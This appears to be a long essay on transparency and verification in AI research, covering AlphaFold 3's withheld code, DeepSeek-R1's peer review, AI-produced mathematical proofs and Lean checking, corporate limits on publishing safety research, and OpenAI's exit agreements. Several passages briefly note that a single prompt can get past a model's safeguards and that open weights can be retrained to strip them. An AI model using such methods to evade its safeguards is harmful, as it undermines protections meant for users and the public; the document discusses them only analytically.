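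Structure predictions are easier to check than most claims about AI, because an experimenter can determine the real structure and compare. CASP, a competition held every two years, does this with proteins whose structures the entrants have never seen. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University, who had signed the letter, made predictions for the 2024 round when AlphaFold 3 was still available only through a website, as he notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. But to find out how often a program is right, and for which molecules, a tester needs to choose the cases and run many predictions. One reader, commenting under Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), thought the complaint ridiculous, since a dozen students could run 7,000 structures a month once DeepMind had raised the limit to 20 a day. That is a fair answer about quantity, but the students could still have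 used only the molecules on DeepMind's list.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs biosecurity, among other factors, in deciding whether authors may withhold code. But Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of research, said in an interview quoted in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source* that the company had to avoid "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that experts had been consulted and that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. The journal therefore gave a safety reason for what looks mainly like a commercial decision.

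*Nature* also argued in an editorial that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a journal, so journals should work with companies. This is a better defence, because DeepMind might otherwise have published only a blog post, and the pseudocode was detailed enough for Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia to start rebuilding the program. But AlQuraishi objected that the journal expects academics to provide their code and had excused a company from doing so. Readers would also assume that the referees had been able to test the claims.

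The protest secured more from DeepMind than the referee had. After more than 500 people had signed, the company promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The release includes the code for running AlphaFold 3 but not the code for training it. Running it requires the model's weights, which only non-commercial organisations may use. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the company grants access to the weights at its "sole discretion". The terms exclude chemists at drug companies, who might be the best people to test the claims about drugs.

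### DeepSeek-R1: referees and open weights

DeepSeek described R1 in a preprint in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. R1 is a language model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, with a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer i earns a reward r_i, for example for being correct. Training then makes the answer more or less likely according to its advantage, A_i:

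A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for that group of answers, so training reinforces an answer only if it scores better than the model's average attempt in that group. Because DeepSeek published the method, other researchers could try it on their own models.

*Nature* published the work that September, along with the referees' reports. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. According to a summary on the forum cdmHUB, the referees pressed DeepSeek on safety testing and on contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. In response, the company clarified the kinds of data it had used, added information on safety and toned down language that made the model sound human. The published material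 also covers the training settings and cost, and the data for the later stages of training, including about 800,000 supervised examples.

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, called the review a very welcome precedent. He thought it would be very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless companies shared much of this process publicly. Referees can ask a company to explain its data, but they cannot verify the explanation without examining the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a commentary that found the training data disclosure still opaque, the work hard to reproduce and the safety evaluations limited.

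Readers of the DeepSeek paper could partly make up for its limited safety evaluations because they had the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can test R1 on new questions thousands of times, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or study its internal activity. The referees could download the weights too, but a few reviewers can try far less than everyone else with a copy. A downloaded copy also does not change, so a critic can repeat a test years later, which may be impossible with a model that a company keeps updating on its own computers. As with other open models, though, the weights do not settle the question of contamination.

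### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematicians can sometimes check a result completely without learning anything about where it came from. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is constant and not zero, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it can never send two different points to the same place. Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where:

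a = (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3x y^2 (4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the two points by hand and calculate the determinant with free software. Hammersley recounts in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (2026) that other mathematicians had validated the counterexample within a day. They did not need to know how Anthropic had trained Claude or how many failed attempts had come first.

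Most proofs are far too long for this, so mathematicians increasingly write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A Lean file contains a formal statement of the theorem and a proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. This check is mechanical, even if finding the proof took great ingenuity. The program applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a famous professor, a stranger or an AI model, which is very close to Merton's universalism.

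People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A Lean file can compile even if it assumes the conclusion as an extra axiom or proves an easier theorem than the one claimed. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026), a self-described non-expert who formalizes theorems, warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles. He recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate directory and using tools that check the finished proofs against them.

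### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or its prompts, and it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families. It had consulted a group of mathematicians about the release, but they did not endorse the findings.

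About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have to follow the argument themselves or wait for a specialist to do it. OpenAI acknowledged that these results might contain errors. That February, it had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised problems is hard to establish without expert review.

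OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three concerned Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a topic that very few people could referee. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae credited outside experts.

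Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without Lean verification would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Others were more impressed. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that citation of other people's work was better in the papers he looked at.

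Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve. These failures don't affect whether a published proof is valid, whereas a drug company can make a useless drug look effective by hiding its failed trials. But the model's failures matter a great deal for claims about the model itself. OpenAI published the results it judged significant, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate.

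A correct proof may also not be new, and it can take someone who knows the literature to notice. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

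Even a Lean proof can leave readers unsure what has been proved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean version. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. If the code does contain a solution, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians reading the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

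OpenAI released less in late October, when it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Their caution is sensible, especially after the complaints about hundreds of unreviewed papers, but OpenAI announced the result without waiting for them. Mathematical results are unusually easy to check once the proof is public, but until then other mathematicians can judge this claim only by the reputations of OpenAI and the committee.

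### Can a safety claim be checked the same way?

A company can often prove that its model can do something by showing one example. OpenAI's valid proofs show that its model can do research mathematics, regardless of how OpenAI trained it. The company could not show as directly that the same model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. It would have to report that people had tried to get such help and failed, and readers would need to know who had tried, with what tools, for how long, and whether the company had trained the model on similar requests.

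A company's claim that its safeguards always hold is easier to refute than to confirm. One prompt that gets past them refutes it, just as one map refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the prompt, no matter who found it. Testing could cover only a minute fraction of the possible prompts. If a model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible prompts just 100 fragments long.

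Mathematicians routinely prove things about infinitely many cases without trying each one, so in principle a company might prove that its model is safe. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, for example that no slight change to a particular image will alter how a network labels it. Frontier models are far larger, but a harder obstacle may be defining "dangerous help" in mathematical terms, which a proof would require. If a company defined it as any answer that contains a phrase from a fixed list, even a valid proof would provide almost no evidence of safety, because the model could still explain the same thing in other words.

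Proof is more feasible for the ordinary software around a model. A program that limits which network addresses an AI agent can contact has a fairly exact job, and engineers could prove that the code does it. Outsiders could check that proof without trusting the company, though they would still have to trust the company to run that code and configure it properly.

A company could also let outsiders check part of its testing. Before testing begins, it could publish a cryptographic hash of its test plan, a short string of characters calculated from the file. When it later released the plan, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan had not changed. This would stop the company from quietly changing the pass mark after seeing the results. It is a modern version of the sealed papers that Boyle left with the Royal Society. The hash would not reveal whether the company had registered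 five plans and released only the one that its model passed. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see all the plans and the complete test records.

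## Google DeepMind's publication limits and the careers of researchers who cannot publish

Since 2025, reports from inside Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described managers delaying or discouraging papers that could help a competitor or embarrass the company. The referees of the AlphaFold 3 paper could at least complain about its missing code, but no referee sees a paper that managers stop inside the company. Outsiders lose the findings, and the researchers' careers may suffer, because scientists usually get credit, and often their next job, for what they have published.

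### The new rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade several staff members before publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing Google's 2017 Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

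DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. It also sometimes blocked papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' models because it did not want to seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

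The blocked comparisons do the most damage to the published record. If DeepMind keeps a training method secret, readers know less, but what they read can still be accurate. If it publishes comparisons only when Gemini does well, readers will overrate Gemini even if every published number is correct, much as doctors overrated antidepressants. Blocking papers about faults in rivals' models also withholds information that anyone relying on those models would want, and DeepMind's staff are among the few people with the skill and computing power to find such faults.

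DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, and began to put products first. Accounts from seven people cannot establish how many papers DeepMind has blocked, but both their accounts and the company's indicate that the rules have become stricter.

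The limits still seem to be in place. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). In September 2026, the company opened the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays by its own and outside researchers on how advanced AI could affect society, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report*. The institute gives some staff a new outlet, but essays on subjects such as economic policy do not replace papers on Gemini's weaknesses.

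In the autumn of 2026, Google stopped requiring new employees to promise never to criticise the company after leaving, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The change does not help researchers who are waiting for approval of a paper.

### The economists who left OpenAI

In December 2025 Wired reported a similar complaint at OpenAI. Four sources said the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, such as the jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing real research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He now works at METR (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused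 of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue*, 2025).

Both accounts could be true. If managers give a research team more policy work, the team may produce fewer awkward findings without anyone rejecting a paper.

OpenAI has kept publishing research on AI's effects on jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether AI is likely to automate them, reorganize them, expand them or leave them mostly alone. In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork, a company that matches freelancers with clients, published *Work at the Frontier*, which describes shifting demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects. These studies show that OpenAI has not banned research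 on jobs, but they cannot settle the complaint, which was about papers that did not appear. To judge it, an outsider would need a list of the studies the team had begun, like the registries for drug trials.

### Why secret work earns so little credit

In 1994 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why rewarding scientists with recognition, as Merton had described, works. Under what they called the priority rule, the first scientist to announce a discovery gets the credit and the second gets almost nothing. An employer cannot easily see how hard or how well a scientist is thinking, so it makes sense to reward results. Scientists can claim priority only by announcing their findings, so the rule encourages them to disclose discoveries as well as make them. The announcement also lets other experts judge whether the discovery deserves credit.

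The priority rule gives little to scientists who come second, and universities soften this by paying a basic salary, often for teaching. Dasgupta and David thought that academic science differs from commercial research in its rewards and its rules about disclosure, rather than in its methods. A chemist who would publish an experiment at a university would keep the same experiment secret at a company.

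If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower pay for jobs that allow it. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by surveying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and comparing the offers made to each person. Comparing salaries across different people could mislead, because open companies might attract better scientists, who can command higher pay anywhere. Stern found that offers with more freedom to do and publish research came with lower pay. The pattern appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person, which suggests that differences in ability had hidden it.

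Stern's sample was small and came from one field, and a job that allows publication may have other attractions. In 2014 Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering how they would trade publication against pay in an industrial job. Most wanted to publish, but how much pay they considered it worth varied widely. A company that restricts publication will therefore most easily keep the researchers who care least about publishing, and they may also be the least inclined to object when the company suppresses a result.

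Credit can even give scientists a reason to publish unfinished work. The philosopher Remco Heesen studied this with a model that *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an essay on an online forum, applies to AI. Scientists race through the stages of a project, and whoever first publishes a stage gets the credit for it. Scientist i needs a time of 1/λ_ij on average to complete stage j, which is worth credit c_j. Heesen proved that scientists who care only about credit will publish each stage as they finish it, provided that for every stage j and every later stage k:

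c_j λ_ij ≥ c_k λ_ik

In other words, an early stage must earn at least as much credit, relative to the time it takes, as a later one. A simplified case shows why. Two equally fast scientists are working on a project with two equally difficult stages, and one has just finished the first. As Heesen assumes, time already spent on a stage does not reduce the expected time left. If she publishes, she gets the credit for the first stage and has an even chance of winning the second. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, which would earn her the credit for both. Otherwise, the rival publishes the first stage, and they compete for the second on equal terms.

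| Credit for first and second stage | Expected credit if she publishes | Expected credit if she keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 10 | 6 | 8 |

Secrecy is the better strategy in this case once the second stage is worth more than twice as much as the first. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that AI companies are probably in that position, because most of the rewards would go to whoever completed the most powerful system. Their researchers may not be, because a good paper on an early step can help someone looking for a job as much as a paper on the last one. DeepMind's embargo makes sense for the company, but its researchers are understandably frustrated.

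### What companies offer instead

Companies can replace much of this credit with money. Fairly junior jobs at AI laboratories can pay $300,000 a year or more, and senior researchers can receive up to $925,000 in total pay, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, puts the median pay of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000. The newsletter suggests that access to models and chips may be even more tempting than money. A researcher who wants to study an unreleased model, or run an experiment that needs thousands of chips, may have to join the company that owns them.

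Researchers can also build a reputation among colleagues. People at leading laboratories told Albergotti that secrecy hardly slows AI research, because staff change jobs so often that companies might as well publish. Nolan reports that, according to the data company Zeki, 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

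One researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer". Zeki's figures suggest this is too strong for people who want to stay in the industry, where former colleagues can vouch for them. It may well be true for someone who wants a university post or is too junior to be known outside one team. DeepMind's contracts have also kept some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

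It is hard to tell whether the publication rules have driven people away. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter rules. But current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025, though it discloses very little about how it builds its models. Most of these people were probably not seeking freedom to publish.

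Dasgupta and David described a bargain in which scientists get credit from strangers by letting them examine the work. Pay and internal reputation may satisfy a researcher who gives up that credit, but they do not replace the outside examination. A researcher who wants a bonus has to satisfy a manager, who may prefer a result that lets the company release its product.

### Safety research that stays inside

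Suppose a researcher discovers that a safeguard fails when users write in a rare language. The company fixes the fault and blocks the paper. Its users are safer, but the researcher has no paper to show the next employer. Other companies have to discover the fault for themselves, perhaps after releasing a model that has it. Nobody outside the company can check whether the fix works or whether the researcher understood the fault correctly.

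*On closed-door AI safety research*, another forum essay, tries to establish how much safety research frontier labs keep to themselves. Its author is confident that they withhold some but much less confident about why. Most of it probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a good paper takes time that a busy team may prefer to spend on the next model, and many small engineering improvements do not seem worth a paper. Labs may also withhold results that could help people misuse a model, or that might end up in training data and teach future models the behaviour they describe.

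The author also suggests several reasons for "safety hoarding", the essay's term for a company holding back important safety work for commercial gain. A company might want customers to think that only its models are safe, or want a head start if the law becomes stricter. It might also have found a safeguard too expensive to use, and not want to be asked why it wasn't using it. These motives are plausible, but there is little evidence for them in AI. The essay's best support comes from another industry, self-driving cars, where interviews found that workers treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

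Accounts from OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company did a lot of safety work but published little of it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He admitted that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution. If that was common, readers would get an overly optimistic picture of the research, because they would mostly hear about solved problems.

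Two people at Anthropic gave a more favourable account. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but had to weigh the effort against the benefit. Both were describing their own employer, and the author spoke to only a few people at any company.

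The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had already tried secrecy without a commercial motive. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI feared that its research on controlling advanced AI might also help others build it. It also wanted its researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first worrying whether it was safe to share.

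In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research effort covered by this policy had largely failed. Neither Soares nor the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus, and MIRI later turned mostly to policy and public communication. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails anyway, but it meant that other researchers learned little about which ideas MIRI had tried or why they had not worked. Another group could easily spend years on the same ideas. Donors also had few results to help them judge whether the work deserved their money.

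### The work that companies do publish

The frontier labs still publish influential safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Among these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Across all the generative AI papers, the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions.

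Papers with corporate involvement might be cited more because companies employ better-known researchers. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, accounted for this much as Stern had accounted for ability, by comparing results for the same person. He identified 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers they wrote with each. At leading AI conferences, papers with corporate involvement averaged 115 citations and the rest averaged 38. Most of this gap came from companies attracting stronger researchers. For the same researcher, corporate involvement still went with 12 to 44 per cent more citations, depending on the method. Yue attributed the increase to the data, computing power and engineers that companies provide.

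These are serious objections to the idea that company research is worthless to outsiders, but a much weaker defence of DeepMind's publication limits. Both studies count only published papers, and Yue's draft is older than the Financial Times report. If a company published only its most impressive results, its average number of citations per paper might even rise. Citations also don't show that a paper was right, since physicists cited Schön's fraudulent papers too.

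Companies also influence what researchers study. Yue found that corporate involvement moved the same researchers towards subjects such as language processing and engineering, and away from joint work with medicine, biochemistry and physics. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk matters that arise after release, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6 per cent, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers lack the companies' records of how people use these systems.

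### Could researchers get credit without full disclosure?

Delayed publication is the easiest compromise. Bell Labs delayed announcing the transistor, and its inventors still became famous. But an AI researcher under embargo runs the same risk they did, that someone else will announce first. A company could reduce that risk by publishing a cryptographic hash of the finished paper, which would later prove that the paper existed by that date. A six-month delay is also long for a safety finding, since the company may have replaced the model by then.

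Software security has a better version of this arrangement. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The maker does not control that deadline, whereas DeepMind's managers decide whether and when a paper about Gemini may appear. AI companies could adopt a similar deadline for most safety findings, with exceptions for weaknesses that cannot be fully repaired, since a published jailbreak might keep working.

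Researchers could receive credit for confidential reports of findings that must stay secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that outside auditors examine a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify whether the company shares enough of it. The same auditors could confirm that a named person had found a serious flaw on a certain date, without describing the flaw. This would give a future employer better evidence than a friend's reference, but the evidence would be much weaker if the company chose the auditors or decided which reports they saw.

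Companies could also share safety findings with each other. In a model by the philosopher Michael Strevens, research groups that agree to pool what they know each become more likely to make a discovery eventually. If sharing speeds up every group in the same proportion, it does not change which group finishes first among those that would have succeeded anyway. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that AI companies are unlikely to share everything on these terms, because leaders who think they are ahead would expect to lose by it. The essay describes an agreement limited to safety as more promising, and says companies might accept one if they all cared about safety at least a little.

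Safety research can also improve a product. OpenAI and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow human intentions, and it helped make chatbots a commercial success. A company asked to share the next such method would therefore have good reason not to call it safety research.

Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made a limited agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities of their models. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description does not appear to cover methods for dealing with those abilities, and it is unclear how binding the agreement is. A stronger agreement could save companies from repeating each other's work and let rival experts correct it. It would also make researchers' findings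 known to their most likely future employers. But university scientists would still be unable to check the findings, and the public would still have to rely on companies that all sell the same kind of product.

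## OpenAI's exit agreements and researchers who own shares in their employer

When managers block a paper, its author can still resign and criticise the company from outside. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares they had already earned. OpenAI has since withdrawn those terms, but many researchers at frontier labs still own part of the company whose safety they judge. While exit terms can stop people from voicing views they already hold, ownership may influence which views they form, and their contracts won't reveal whether it has.

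### What OpenAI asked of people who left

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work, and people who leave normally keep whatever has vested. Under OpenAI's documents, however, departing employees could lose vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause (a promise not to criticise the company) or if they later broke that promise.

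Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put at risk equity that TIME values at about $2 million and that he thought was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets because of the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

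Kelsey Piper of Vox described the exit agreement on 17 May, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. It bound former employees for life, and even acknowledging that it existed violated it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. For example, William Saunders, who had worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, left in February and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why.

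Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Piper then obtained the documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers threatening former employees with the loss of their equity. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but he was responsible for it either way. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presented his statement alongside Piper's second report, which described two cases in which people had only seven days to accept a long and complicated agreement.

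Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promises unless the company had promised the same in return. Altman may well be right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but the fear of losing it was enough to get people to sign.

Anthropic had used a milder version of these agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company had stopped using them.

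### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to stop using vested equity to punish it. They wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after every other way of reporting them had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

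TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI. All four who still worked there withheld their names. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about. OpenAI had dropped its exit terms less than two weeks earlier, so its staff evidently had other fears, such as losing their jobs.

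The letter described no specific incident, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) asked what the letter's signatories had left out. The complaint is fair, since nobody can check a general warning. But people under confidentiality agreements could hardly give details, and they were asking for permission to.

### The complaint to the regulator, and SB 53

In July 2024 the press learned that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Under SEC rules, a company may not impede anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to rewards for such reports and seek the company's consent before giving confidential information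 to federal authorities. They asked for swift and aggressive enforcement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

The law firm KKC called the contracts illegal in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), but KKC earns its money from whistleblower cases and is not a neutral judge. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) was more careful, writing in his 1 August letter to Altman that the agreements "may be stifling" employees who wanted to make legally protected disclosures to regulators.

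The SEC's rule covers financial wrongdoing, which a dangerous model may not involve. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to what the letter asked for. It bars developers of frontier models from adopting any policy or contract that stops certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

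SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on older laws. The protections apply to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports to journalists or other scientists. A researcher can therefore warn the government and still be unable to show her evidence to the experts best able to judge it.

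Nor does the law help if the researcher has persuaded herself that there is nothing to report.

### How much the staff own

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had sold shares before either company was listed on a stock market. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic arranged a sale in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, and the sellers included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

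Anthropic sold shares to the public that November at $83 each. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) reports that its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion. The average was about $44 million, though a few very large holdings pull it up. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* relays estimates that 96 per cent of the staff held more than $1 million and that about 2,800 people, over half the staff, held more than $10 million. These figures rest partly on data from a marketplace for private shares and may be inaccurate, but even half these amounts would far exceed a salary.

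OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It then delayed the listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026).

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his equity when he resigned in September 2026, before the company's listing. He had worked there for four months, and none of his equity would have vested for another two. He warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later.

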